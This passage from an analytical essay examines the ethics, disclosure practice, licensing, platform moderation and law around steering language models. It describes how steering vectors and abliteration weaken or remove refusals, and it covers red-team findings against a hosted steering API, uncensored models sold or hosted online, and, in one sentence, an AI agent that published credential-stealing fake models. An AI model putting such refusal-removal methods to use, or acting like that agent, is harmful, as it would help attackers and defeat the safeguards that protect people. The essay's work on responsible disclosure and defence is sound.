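A more cautious approach is to present the results as diagnostics and not as advice on deployment. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) do this in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, for a technical reason as well as an ethical one. They reported the best score from many combinations of layer and strength, and they acknowledge that a company choosing one setting in advance could get worse results. They still ask people who build practical systems to include safety checks for the task. *SteerCheck* (2026) describes a method for auditing whether steering works reliably, and likewise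 does not present it as a safety guarantee. Such warnings help careful readers, but they can't stop a company from using the published method.

Some papers propose no specific rules for people who use their methods. *Steering by Influence* (2026) acknowledges that steering can induce undesirable behaviour and says its toxic outputs were only for evaluation, but it sets no conditions for using its public code. Miehling and colleagues admit that someone could use IBM's toolkit to make a model comply with a harmful request. They argue that people already exploit these mechanisms and that better tools help researchers understand and reduce the risks.

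Miehling and colleagues place no duties on users, but they plan to add tests for changes a user didn't think to check. These tests could do more to prevent accidental harm than EasySteer's principles. A developer who has never read an ethics statement might still run a test that comes with the software, and would then have results to put in a notice.

Few of these papers mention disclosure to users. Nelwan and Wicaksono do, but the ethics statements by Morise, Raj, Riedler and colleagues, Ye and colleagues, and Miehling and colleagues do not. None of these passages refers to a shared code on steering from a laboratory, conference or standards body. Such a code may exist, but a developer who wanted to follow EasySteer's "relevant ethical guidelines" would not learn of it from these papers.

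## When researchers should publish a weakness in safeguards

Vulnerability disclosure means telling developers or the public about a weakness in a model or its safeguards, and the information can help attackers as well as defenders. It differs from telling customers that a chatbot is steered, which helps them decide whether to use it. A medical service that openly reduces refusals informs its users of a change without revealing a flaw. Vulnerability disclosure becomes relevant when, for example, a researcher discovers that a popular formatting vector weakens refusals, whether or not the researcher has users to inform.

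### Coordinated disclosure in software

Software researchers usually disclose flaws through a process called coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the company that makes the program. The company confirms the flaw and sends users a fix, and the researcher then publishes the details. Many researchers set a deadline, because without one a company could keep the flaw secret and never fix it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives companies 90 days.

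Suppose a few people already know about a flaw and misuse it five times a month, and publication would raise this to 50. If the repair takes three months, publishing at once causes 45 extra cases of misuse a month, or 135 in total. Waiting avoids all of them if everyone installs the repair before the details come out, but in practice some people are slow to install it. Anthropic notes in a 2026 post about the safeguards on its model Claude Fable 5 that attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public report or from the patch itself.

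This system works because someone can fix the program and the people who have copies of it want the fix. A bank, for example, installs a patch to keep other people out of its computers.

### Hosted services and released weights

Coordinated disclosure works well for hosted steering because the provider can withdraw a feature, cap the steering strength or filter the model's answers, and the change reaches every customer at once. Korznikov and colleagues tested Goodfire's public API and found that a harmless-looking style feature led the model to answer harmful requests. A provider could act on a finding like this before it is published.

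This weakness would be harder to repair completely than a software bug. Most of the features in Korznikov and colleagues' larger experiment overcame at least one refusal, so withdrawing a single feature would leave many others that could do the same. An output filter would probably protect customers better. A researcher could reasonably agree to publish once the provider has a filter running, because the provider may never achieve a complete repair.

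Coordinated disclosure mostly fails for released weights because the developer can't change the copies people already have. The developer can train a better-protected model, and a company that runs an open-weight chatbot may be glad to switch to it, but someone who wants answers to harmful requests will keep the old version. In the example above, a three-month delay would still avoid 135 cases, but the extra 45 cases a month would begin once the researcher published, and no repair would end them.

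The developer may also learn nothing new from private notice. When journalists reported in May 2026 that people were removing the refusals from Google's and Meta's open models, Google called this "a known technical challenge facing all open models", according to Akerman.

Other steering flaws fall between these cases:

| Where the weakness is | Who can fix it | What private notice can achieve |
|---|---|---|
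| A feature on a hosted steering service | The provider | Protection for every customer before publication |
| A ready-made vector in an open-source toolkit | The toolkit's maintainers, then each company that uses the vector | A corrected vector for new users and a warning to known ones |
| A company's own steered chatbot | That company | Time to retest the chatbot and change the steering |
| The trained refusals in a released model | Nobody, for copies already downloaded | Better protection in the next model |

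A weakness in a general method is even harder to report privately, because nobody has a list of the companies that use the method. Publication may be the only way to reach them.

### The reasons researchers give for publishing

Xiong and colleagues rely on this last point. They acknowledge that attackers could use their findings, but argue that the weakness exists whether or not anyone discloses it. They built their vectors from harmless data, so developers may be deploying weakened models without realising it. They conclude that the benefits of exposing the problem, including the chance to develop defences, outweigh the risks.

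Whether to publish a weakness should depend on who learns something useful from it. The fact that the weakness already exists is not enough to justify publication, because more attackers will try to exploit it once it is announced. In the case of Xiong and colleagues, this test favours publication. The attackers in their experiments couldn't see or control the steering. They only sent requests, and both the attack programs and the two steering methods came from earlier papers. An attacker who reads the paper learns mainly that steered services may be easier targets, which a few attempts would also reveal. Developers, who would otherwise have had little reason to suspect a JSON vector, learn to test the steered model before release.

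Li and colleagues also concede that people could misuse their findings. They argue that steering is becoming a powerful way to control models, so researchers need to understand its dangers in order to reduce them. They offer an explanation and a partial remedy, and promise to release their code. They don't foresee "any direct negative applications" of the evaluation framework itself.

Code that measures how much each steering vector weakens a model's refusals can help developers avoid the worst vector or attackers find it. Explaining which part of a vector weakens refusals also helps both groups, since developers can remove that part and attackers can use it. The added danger seems small, though. Anyone able to run the code on an open-weight model has simpler ways to remove its refusals, while a developer who wants to audit a steered model has few ready alternatives.

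Some results support the claim that defences need study. Li and Kasneci's learned correction, which brought three steered models back to about their original safety, addresses the problem these papers describe. But it helps only people who want their models to refuse harmful requests. Someone steering a downloaded model to get harmful answers won't apply it, so future defences are a better reason for publishing accidental weaknesses than for publishing deliberate attacks.

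Korznikov and colleagues write that they disclosed their findings in *The Rogue Scalpel* to encourage stronger safety mechanisms and to warn against treating changes to a model's internals as inherently safe. Their experiments with random directions and harmless features are enough to support that warning. The paper also describes how to turn the accidental failures into a deliberate attack, but readers can take the warning seriously without that description.

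Companies often dismiss a flaw as theoretical until somebody exploits it, so researchers may need a working attack to persuade them. The researchers could demonstrate it privately to the providers of hosted steering, who are best placed to respond, and tell the public only that it succeeded.

None of the three groups reports in the main text of its paper that it notified a provider or developer before publishing, though they may have done so without mentioning it. Notice also matters less for Xiong and colleagues and for Li and colleagues, who tested downloaded models that no developer could have repaired remotely. For the Goodfire test, it would help readers to know whether and when the company heard about the problem. A sentence saying so is easy to add, and if it became customary, researchers who hadn't thought about giving notice would have to consider it.

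### Arditi's later view

The history of the refusal direction supports both sides. Akerman traces the automated removal of refusals to research that has been public since 2024, so there is some evidence for the objection that papers make misuse easier. But Li and colleagues calculated the refusal direction with the method that Arditi and colleagues published that year, and used the direction to explain why some harmless vectors weaken refusals. Without that method, accidental damage would have been harder to diagnose, though another team might well have found the same direction soon afterwards.

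In November 2026, Stokel-Walker reported in *Transformer* that Arditi felt "a bit torn" about platforms that host modified models. The remark doesn't show that he regrets the paper, but it does suggest that the question is less settled for him than it was in 2024.

A published method may keep working on later models, and publication is as hard to reverse as releasing a model's weights. It would therefore be more prudent for researchers to estimate the risk for models likely to appear over the next few years, and to ask whether the paper would still be worth publishing if those models were much more capable.

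### Programmes for reporting flaws

Researchers who want to report a flaw privately need somewhere to send it. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Shayne Longpre, Kevin Klyman, Ruth Appel and colleagues argue that outsiders who find flaws in general-purpose AI systems lack much of the support available to software researchers. They propose a standard form for flaw reports and want companies to run broad reporting programmes that protect good-faith researchers from legal action. They also call for shared arrangements for sending each report to everyone the flaw may affect.

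The proposal covers flaws in AI systems generally rather than setting rules for steering, but a report that a hosted feature weakens refusals would fit it easily. The shared arrangements would be especially useful for steering because several companies may use the same toolkit or build vectors in the same way. They would still reach only the companies someone had identified.

In 2026 Anthropic launched a narrower programme that lets security researchers submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform where companies receive reports of flaws. Anthropic also published an early draft of a scale for rating such jailbreaks. It is developing the scale with industry partners so that companies and governments can discuss the danger of a jailbreak in the same terms.

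The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), where CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak's initial level depends on four scores:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets, tasks or types of attack it works on.
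- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

A jailbreak that provides no capability gain is rated CJS-0, however easy it is to find and use. Otherwise, the sum of the scores sets a minimum rating. Assessors can assign a higher rating, for instance when a fix is unlikely soon, but not a lower one.

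Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell before any other tool could would be serious. The same jailbreak would score zero for capability gain today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

Neither the programme nor the scale covers steering. Anthropic defines jailbreaks as unusual ways of prompting a model, and ordinary customers have no access to Fable 5's activations. Both are also limited to cybersecurity. The classifiers whose failures the scale is meant to rate don't cover scams that involve no malware, for example. Someone who found that a steering feature on another company's service produced scam emails would have to report it elsewhere.

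The scale is still useful for thinking about publishing steering research. Weakening the refusals of an old 8-billion-parameter model would probably score close to zero for capability gain, since attackers can already get more help from other free models. The same technique could score much higher on a model that writes working exploits, unless copies without refusals were already available. Researchers have little control over the capability gain or breadth of a weakness they find, but they do affect how easy it is to discover and weaponize. A technique gets the maximum score for discoverability if it is public, and can score zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Releasing code makes the technique easier to weaponize.

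### Between full publication and silence

A researcher can publish the results and leave out the code. For a warning like Xiong and colleagues', the results are most of what a developer needs. But without the code, other researchers find it harder to check the results, and checking is important in this field. Korznikov and colleagues' figures for random directions changed between versions of their paper, and in Xiong and colleagues' experiments, two automated judges gave very different results for the same model. Discrepancies like these are much easier to explain with access to the code.

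Withholding code also offers little protection if the paper explains the method fully. Steering is simple arithmetic, and a competent programmer, perhaps with an AI coding agent, could rebuild most of these experiments from a clear description. A better compromise may be to release the code that tests a steered model but leave out any code that searches for the most damaging vector. An attacker could write the missing part, but a novice would find that harder than running a finished program. The decision is largely the researcher's, because GitHub, the main site for sharing code, permits code that people could misuse. According to Akerman, GitHub cites the code's educational value and its benefit to security researchers.

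Delaying publication is most useful when a known provider can act in the meantime. For a released model, a short delay might give the developer time to add a defence to the next version and give companies running the current one time to prepare. A long delay is harder to justify. If the weakness is accidental and the affected companies are unknown, they will keep serving weakened models to the public while the researcher waits. An attacker may also find the weakness independently.

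Sharing the details with vetted researchers avoids some of these problems, because experts can check the work and build defences before the details become public. Z.ai did something similar when it gave security partners two weeks with GLM-5.3 before releasing the weights. But deciding whom to trust is difficult. Anthropic expects to block penetration testing and other high-risk security work on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to "known good actors". If a large company finds this difficult, a university team of five can hardly vet people fairly from all over the world. It could more easily send the details to a short list of people who clearly need them, such as the maintainers of steering toolkits, the safety teams at hosted services and the staff of a government institute like AISI.

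Another option is to release the code but withhold ready-made vectors and exact settings, as *Sweep Less, Steer More* does. This does little harm to research, because a vector normally fits only one model and other researchers can calculate their own. It also gives limited protection, because anyone who can run the code may be able to recreate the vector. The policy mainly stops people who would load a finished vector into a convenient tool but don't know how to make one. It would have achieved less for Li and colleagues, who took their traits from work whose vectors were already public.

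A researcher who finds a flaw in a hosted service could give the provider the exact feature, settings and test requests, and agree with it on a publication date. The paper could then report how often the steered model complied but describe the feature only as a control for writing style, so that readers would understand the risk but couldn't reproduce the attack in a few minutes. Once the provider had added a filter, the researcher could release the remaining details for others to check. If the method removes refusals from released models, waiting for a repair makes no sense, and the researcher has to decide whether defenders need the full details at all.

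## What licences and hosting platforms can enforce

The licence of a published steering toolkit determines what other people may do with the code. Xu and colleagues released EasySteer under Apache-2.0, a widely used open-source licence that contains none of their three principles.

### What EasySteer's licence permits

Copyright law normally stops people from copying or changing someone else's software without permission, and a licence gives that permission. Apache-2.0 lets anyone copy, modify, publish and sell the software, and it doesn't restrict what they use it for. Someone who passes the code on has to include the licence, keep the existing copyright notices and mark any files they changed. The licence also covers patents in the contributed code, but a user who sues, claiming that the software infringes a patent, loses that protection.

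Downloading EasySteer does not involve agreeing to its ethics statement. A company that used it to steer a chatbot without telling customers would violate the statement's transparency principle but not the licence, so Xu and colleagues would have no legal claim against the company.

The copyright holders of software released under Apache-2.0 could put the next version under a research-only licence. But Apache-2.0's copyright permission is irrevocable, so anyone could go on using and developing the current version. The new version would also no longer meet the Open Source Initiative's Open Source Definition, under which a licence must not restrict anyone from using a program in a particular field. Business is one of the definition's examples, and a research-only condition would exclude most business use.

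This rule lets a programmer combine forty open-source packages without asking forty owners whether the finished product counts as a legitimate use. If each package had its own list of acceptable purposes, the product would have to satisfy every list.

The transparency principle might fit into an open-source licence more easily. The AGPL, an approved open-source licence, already requires anyone who runs a modified program as an online service to offer its users the source code. A duty to tell users that a model is steered would be similar, since it would still let companies use the software in any field.

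### Licences that forbid particular uses

Some developers choose a behavioural-use licence, which allows most uses, including commercial ones, but forbids those on a list. The best-known family is the Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL. They typically forbid using the model to break the law, exploit minors or harass people. Anyone who passes on the model must pass on the restrictions too.

| Licence | Steering a commercial chatbot's tone | Steering a model to write scam messages | Open source by the definition? |
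|---|---|---|---|
| Apache-2.0 | Allowed | No licence condition against it, though fraud is illegal | Yes |
| Research-only | Forbidden | Forbidden | No |
| Behavioural-use | Allowed | Forbidden | No |

Daniel McDuff and colleagues estimated in 2024 that about 40,000 software and model repositories had adopted such licences by the end of 2023. That probably overstates how many developers chose one independently, because people who modify a restricted model have to keep its restrictions, so one popular model can account for many repositories. The estimate also doesn't measure whether users comply with the licences. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) describes the enforcement of use restrictions as uneven.

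Large companies often write their own rules for how their models may be used. Meta's licence for Llama 3 requires users to follow a separate acceptable use policy, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. Someone who steers a Llama 3 model with EasySteer is therefore subject to Meta's restrictions, even though the toolkit has none. Stability AI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) applies to both research and commercial work, and to people who run the company's models on their own machines.

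A licence that lists forbidden uses doesn't necessarily forbid removing a model's refusals. Someone who removes them may break no rule until they use the model for something on the list. Meta's policy for Llama 3.2 also forbids intentionally removing safety measures. This kind of rule is easier to enforce against people who publish modified models, because anyone can see the upload. But it also seems to cover an evaluator who removes refusals to find out what a model can do.

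### From a breach to a lawsuit

If someone steers a Llama model on a home computer to write scam messages, a victim could sue for fraud but generally couldn't sue under the licence, which is between Meta and the user. Meta could try to sue under it. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that breaking the conditions of an open-source licence can infringe copyright, even when the owner gives the software away. That case was about code written by people, and it is unsettled whether copyright also protects model weights, which a training program produces. If it doesn't, Meta would have to rely on contract law, and someone who got the model from a friend may never have agreed to a contract.

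Meta would first have to find out about the breach, but Michigan Public notes that developers can't monitor models on users' own computers. Steering also leaves less evidence than a lasting edit because it doesn't change the model file. Police who seized the computer might find the vector, but they would then have a fraud case, and the licence would add little to it. An analysis of Stability AI's model licence by ConductAtlas likewise concludes that the company can't enforce its use rules on models that people host themselves.

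If Meta won, a court could order this user to stop and delete the model, but the order wouldn't affect others who already had copies.

Licences work better against companies that sell products. A company can be located and has money to lose, and its lawyers usually read the licence before launch. Behavioural-use licences therefore mostly restrain organisations already inclined to follow rules, but they are still useful against accidental harm. A licence could require companies to test whether a steered model still refuses harmful requests before offering it to the public, and business customers could ask to see the results.

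A licence can also give a hosting platform a reason to act. Hugging Face removed several models that imitated Chinese president Xi Jinping singing. A co-founder said that making models for "political purposes" broke the terms of software that one of them was built on, and that impersonation without consent broke Hugging Face's own rules. The platform removed the models without a court case, but it applied its rules unevenly. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that similar models of Joe Biden stayed up.

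### Hugging Face's rules

Hugging Face users agree to its content policy as part of the terms of service, according to ConductAtlas' *Content Policy Incorporated into Terms of Service*. The policy therefore binds uploaders in a way that EasySteer's ethics statement doesn't. The May 2026 text, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code. Hugging Face can remove such content and suspend the uploader's account.

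These clauses don't mention refusals. A model that doesn't refuse requests might help someone write malware, but its maker may have intended it for fiction or frank medical answers. Stokel-Walker also notes that removing a model's safeguards doesn't necessarily mean it was designed for attacks. The platform usually has to infer the purpose from the model's name and description, so an uploader could make a forbidden model look permitted by rewriting the page.

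Another part of the policy may apply more widely. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, users must act to reduce the risk of misuse before they upload content that could generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. Removing a model's refusals does nearly the opposite. Read strictly, this duty could cover many models that nobody designed for attacks, though Hugging Face might accept a warning or an access form as enough.

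Hugging Face has also reserved the right to moderate content outside its listed categories, as ConductAtlas notes, but it seems reluctant to use such powers freely. In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), the company said it preferred users and uploaders to settle conflicts together, with the platform "intervening only when necessary".

### The October 2026 removal

In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a no-refusals version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had marketed for offensive cyber use. When Stokel-Walker looked in November, the same uploader still offered several models advertised as unrestricted or abliterated, including another version of GLM-5.3 that users could download after accepting conditions.

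This difference fits the policy, since only the removed model had an explicitly offensive label. But other uploaders were still offering models marketed for cyberattacks. One described its version of GLM-5.3 as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and claimed that in tests the model had produced working ransomware and keyloggers, which secretly record what a person types. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one such model and not the others.

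Security companies also use the word "offensive" for attacks that a client has authorised, so the word alone doesn't show a breach of the policy. But a claim to have produced working ransomware looks very close to what the policy forbids. Hugging Face may have acted on a complaint about one model without reviewing the rest.

Hugging Face could afford to check the rest. At half an hour each, the roughly 6,500 models with relevant labels would take one moderator 3,250 hours, or less than two years of work. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face makes a lack of money an even weaker explanation for not checking. Writing a clear rule for the moderator to apply would be harder.

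Uploaders could respond by dropping the labels. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) describes a way to find unlabelled models by mapping the links between models and their training datasets, then using a few known examples to predict which others are uncensored. For instance, a model trained on data with the refusals deliberately removed is probably uncensored. The method should work less well for abliterated models, which need no new training data, and for uploaders who hide where a model came from. Testing each suspicious model on a set of harmful requests would be more direct but more expensive.

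Hugging Face acted quickly against ordinary malware later that autumn. On 24 November an AI agent published fake models that stole passwords and other credentials, and the platform disabled all 13 repositories the same day, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Dobler's *Hugging Face sperrt fünf KI-Modelle mit versteckten Befehlen für Schadsoftware* (2026) reports that the platform blocked five more models days later. A security researcher had found them by scanning all 3.27 million public model repositories on the site. At least two were advertised as "uncensored" and contained a hidden Windows program that gave an attacker remote control of the computer.

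These cases were easier to judge than the October one because a file that installs a hidden program is harmful whatever its description says, and software can search for such files. A model without refusals contains no such program, and the harm depends on what its owner asks it to do.

### How GitHub treats security code

GitHub, which hosts EasySteer's code, has dealt with a similar problem for longer. In 2021 it removed a researcher's working exploit for flaws in Microsoft's email software. Security researchers objected, partly because Microsoft owns GitHub, and GitHub then clarified its rules. It now expressly allows dual-use security code, including exploits and malware published for research, but forbids using the site to directly support unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, such as by delivering malware or controlling hacked computers.

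GitHub may restrict access to dual-use code that attackers are widely abusing in an ongoing campaign. It usually does this by requiring a login, and removes the code only as a last resort.

GitHub's rules therefore depend mainly on how people use its site, while Hugging Face's clause on cyberattacks depends on what the content is designed to do. GitHub might have kept up the model that Hugging Face removed in October, because giving a model a boastful label isn't an attack. GitHub's approach protects researchers from being judged on a moderator's guess about their motives. It works less well for models, because an attacker who runs one at home leaves no evidence of the abuse on the platform. Published exploits also tend to become less dangerous as people fix the flaw, whereas a model without refusals can be used against new targets.

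### The dispute over removals

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert, thinks there may need to be "some conversations" with Hugging Face about offering these models to everyone. He also accepts that they help security professionals investigate flaws, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese account of Stokel-Walker's article. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the possible benefits don't justify the risks, and points out that nobody can control a model after its release.

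Weidmann, who wrote the best-known program for removing refusals, says that most of the demand comes from legitimate research. Arditi would like a middle way between models that their developers control completely and models with almost no restrictions. 何 reports that Arditi wants researchers to study ways of customising a model without removing every safeguard. A hosting platform could support this by treating models that make fewer mistaken refusals differently from models that never refuse, but it would have to test the models rather than rely on their labels.

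One objection to removing models is that they move elsewhere. In 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real people, many of which had been used to make nonconsensual pornography. Its users organised to save the models and uploaded thousands of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a copy of one of the five malware models remained on another host, Ollama, after Hugging Face had disabled the original.

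The Civitai case is good evidence that a ban on one site doesn't make models disappear, but weaker evidence that removals are useless. Civitai announced the ban in advance, so users had time to copy the models, and Hugging Face gave them a large, well-known site to upload them to. If the main hosts all had similar rules, people would have to rely on more obscure sites or file-sharing networks. Some casual users would give up, though determined ones would still find the models. Others, including honest researchers, might download malware from a site with weaker checks.

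Removals also work better for large files. GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes, as Cornelißen reports in *GLM-5.3* (2026), so a copy is expensive to store and slow to share without a big host. A steering vector for one layer of an 8-billion-parameter model has 4,096 numbers, which take up about 8 kilobytes at two bytes each, small enough to paste into an email. A platform can make the largest modified models less convenient to get, but it can hardly stop people from sharing vectors.

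Safeguards can hinder legitimate work, as Hugging Face itself found. In July 2026 it disclosed that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into its network. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026) reports that its team first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but this failed. Such an analysis involves giving a model large amounts of real attack data, which safeguards can easily mistake for an attempt to cause harm. Boudier recommends that companies prepare an open model on their own machines before they need it. This supports access to open models with fewer mistaken refusals, but it doesn't show that defenders need a model that never refuses, or that a platform has to offer one to anonymous visitors.

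A platform can also restrict a model without removing it. It could leave the model out of search results, require an account or ask users to state their purpose. Users can lie, but the platform would have a record of who downloaded the file. Either requirement would take a researcher a few minutes to meet.

### Selling access to a model without refusals

A company that runs a modified model on its own servers has far more control than a platform that distributes files. At the end of August 2026, the Palo Alto start-up Abliteration began selling access to a model it had built on GLM-5.3. Customers can use it through a web browser or an API.

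The licence for GLM-5.3 doesn't seem to have been an obstacle. Cornelißen notes that it isn't the MIT licence, which has almost no conditions. However, the website Fame Systems says it allows commercial reuse. The licence's other terms determine whether Z.ai could object to the removal of refusals.

An Abliteration spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company's models won't write about child sexual abuse or self-harm. According to the company's website, *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API*, customers can also add their own rules, which let the software allow, refuse, rewrite or redact a request, or pass it on for review. A bank could use these rules to keep a testing tool away from customer records, but a customer who wants help with a crime has no reason to add them.

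Abliteration.ai also promises to keep no record of requests and answers by default. Security firms have good reason to want this, since their prompts may describe flaws in a client's systems. But without records, a provider can't easily investigate a complaint or notice a pattern of misuse, and so loses much of the advantage of hosting. In September the company had not yet introduced robust identity checks, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*.

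Some of the company's other protections were unfinished in May. Its documentation from that month, *LLM image moderation API* (2026), says that it checked customers' images with a moderation service from OpenAI. It had not yet built a tool to recognise known images of child abuse, which it described as necessary before a public launch to businesses. It also passed videos to the model unchecked, although it checked the accompanying text. The company may have closed these gaps since.

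Its co-founder, Devon, argues that defenders have to reproduce what criminals do, and that the service lets them "move as fast as possible". SC Media reports that some security firms find such models valuable for advanced testing, while others prefer to fine-tune existing ones. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, compares models without refusals to "sociopaths" and expects people to use them for harm. The investor Ejaaz Amahadeen describes a "nightmare scenario" in which a grey market develops for modified versions of mainstream models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations finds it alarming that American companies can sell dangerous capabilities without regulation.

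Tests by TechCrunch give the critics some direct evidence. Wright (2026) reports in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘* that the service agreed to write code for stealing passwords from a browser and to help with growing a dangerous pathogen. The tests don't prove that the answers would work, but they show that the company's own limits didn't cover some very serious requests.

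On 23 October the company launched a cheaper model, built on one from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Earlier that week, researchers had disclosed two major flaws in PHP, a programming language that about seven in ten websites use. Defenders needed help finding and repairing vulnerable sites, which was a case for a cheap, capable model. But attackers wanted to find the same sites, and without good identity checks the company couldn't reliably tell the two groups apart.

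Suppliers may have more influence over such a company than the developer of the original model does. Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors, without a court ruling. According to its documentation from May, Abliteration relied on OpenAI for moderation and on an outside cloud service to run its model. Either supplier could refuse to serve it. Such pressure can work within days, but it can also close a lawful business that has no court to appeal to.

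## What the law asks of those who modify, host or sell a model

A supplier can drop a company like Abliteration without accusing it of breaking the law, but a government needs a statute to act against it. Most of the relevant statutes punish harmful acts, such as fraud, computer intrusion or preparing a terrorist attack, whether the person used a steered model, an ordinary chatbot or no AI at all. The EU, the US and the UK seem to have no general law in force that would punish someone for removing a model's safeguards if nobody was harmed, though new European and British rules on sexual images come close for that one type of content.

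### The toolkit's author

Xu and colleagues have almost no duties under the EU's AI Act for publishing EasySteer. The Act mainly regulates AI models and AI systems. A system is a model plus whatever people need to use it, such as a chat window, and a steering library is only a component. From December 2027, companies that supply components for certain high-risk systems, such as software for sorting job applications, will have to agree in writing to give the system's provider the information it needs. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, keeps an exemption for tools released under a free and open-source licence, so a company that built EasySteer into hiring software would have to investigate the side effects itself.

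Under British criminal law, the liability of a tool's maker depends on what they knew or intended. The Fraud Act 2006 makes it an offence to supply a program knowing that it is designed for fraud, or intending that someone use it for fraud. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 is stricter about hacking tools, because a supplier can commit an offence if they believe that someone is likely to use the tool in an attack. Developers of a general steering toolkit should not be liable under either Act, but an uploader who advertised a model's ability to write working ransomware would have a weaker defence.

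Britain has also passed a ban on one kind of AI tool, defined by its purpose. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a "thing" for creating sexual images of children, with a maximum sentence of five years. A thing can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, which is broad enough to include a modified model file or a steering vector. The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April, but section 72 was still not in force in late July. According to Mondaq, section 99 creates a similar offence for "nudification" tools, which make fake intimate images.

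A person can commit the section 72 offence by adapting an image model for this purpose, even before producing any pictures. A general program for removing refusals from text models has a different purpose, so the section shouldn't apply to it.

The section has defences for preventing or investigating crime, for the intelligence services and for people working with Ofcom, the communications regulator. It has no separate defence for a company's safety testers. Unless another provision authorised them, they would have to argue that they were preventing crime.

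### The person who steers a model

The AI Act gives a model's provider, usually the company that trained it, duties such as respecting copyright law. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. According to the European Commission, these include the loss of control over a model. Someone who modifies a model can become the provider of a new one and take on duties of their own.

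The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider. According to the law firm Freshfields's summary, the test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes such a change if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the modifier can't estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps) for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model.

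Building a steering vector takes far less. Suppose a developer runs 2,000 short texts, each 200 tokens long, through a model with 8 billion parameters. That is 400,000 tokens, and processing one token takes roughly two operations per parameter:

2 × (8 × 10⁹) × 400,000 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP

The lower of the two fixed thresholds is 10²³ / 3, or about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, which is 5 million times as much. The developer would have to process about 2 trillion tokens to reach it. The real threshold for such a model is probably higher. PPC Land reports that the guidelines' example models, with only 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters, took up to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train.

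More elaborate steering also falls far below the threshold. Li and Kasneci's search for a safer vector took up to two hours on one data-centre chip. If the chip performed 10¹⁵ operations a second throughout, the total would be at most 7.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than 1/4,000 of the threshold. Training a large set of sparse autoencoders takes much more compute, but they only read the model's activations, so it is doubtful that training them modifies the model.

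Removing refusals, which Arditi and colleagues estimate costs only a few dollars, also falls far below the threshold. Computing power is a poor measure of danger here, because removing them from a model that can write exploits may change the risk far more than months of expensive training to improve the model's Finnish.

The underlying test might still apply to such a change, because it mentions systemic risk. The law blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025) notes that regulators are to judge significance case by case. However, the European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, which it identifies with crossing the one-third threshold. The guidelines don't bind the courts, so a judge could disagree. Anyone who became a provider this way would have duties only for the modification, mainly to document it.

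A company that offers a steered chatbot under its own name has other duties, because it is the provider of an AI system even if it isn't the model's provider. The transparency rules in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Reed Smith, they cover AI that deals directly with people, synthetic content, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, and deepfakes or text on matters of public interest. EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus* describes the duty as telling people that they are interacting with AI or that AI generated the content. Providers must also mark synthetic content as artificial. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) reports that systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply with the marking rule, a grace period that has now ended.

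None of these rules requires a company to disclose steering. The maker of a companion chatbot can comply by telling users they are talking to an AI, without mentioning that it steered the model to sound affectionate. A company that followed EasySteer's voluntary transparency principle would disclose more. A separate part of the Act bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that cause significant harm, and that ban could cover an extreme case of covert steering.

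From 2 December 2027, providers of the high-risk systems listed in the Act, such as hiring software, will have to meet requirements for accuracy and robustness. A company that substantially modifies such a system becomes its provider, and the original provider generally has to tell it about known limitations and failures. If adding a steering vector counts as a substantial modification, the company will have to ensure that the steered system meets these requirements. This is the closest the Act comes to making companies test each steering configuration, but it covers only a small part of what people do with steering.

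Someone who steers a model for personal use has no duties as a "deployer", because the Act's definition excludes personal, non-professional activity, but they must still obey the criminal law.

### Publishing and hosting a modified model

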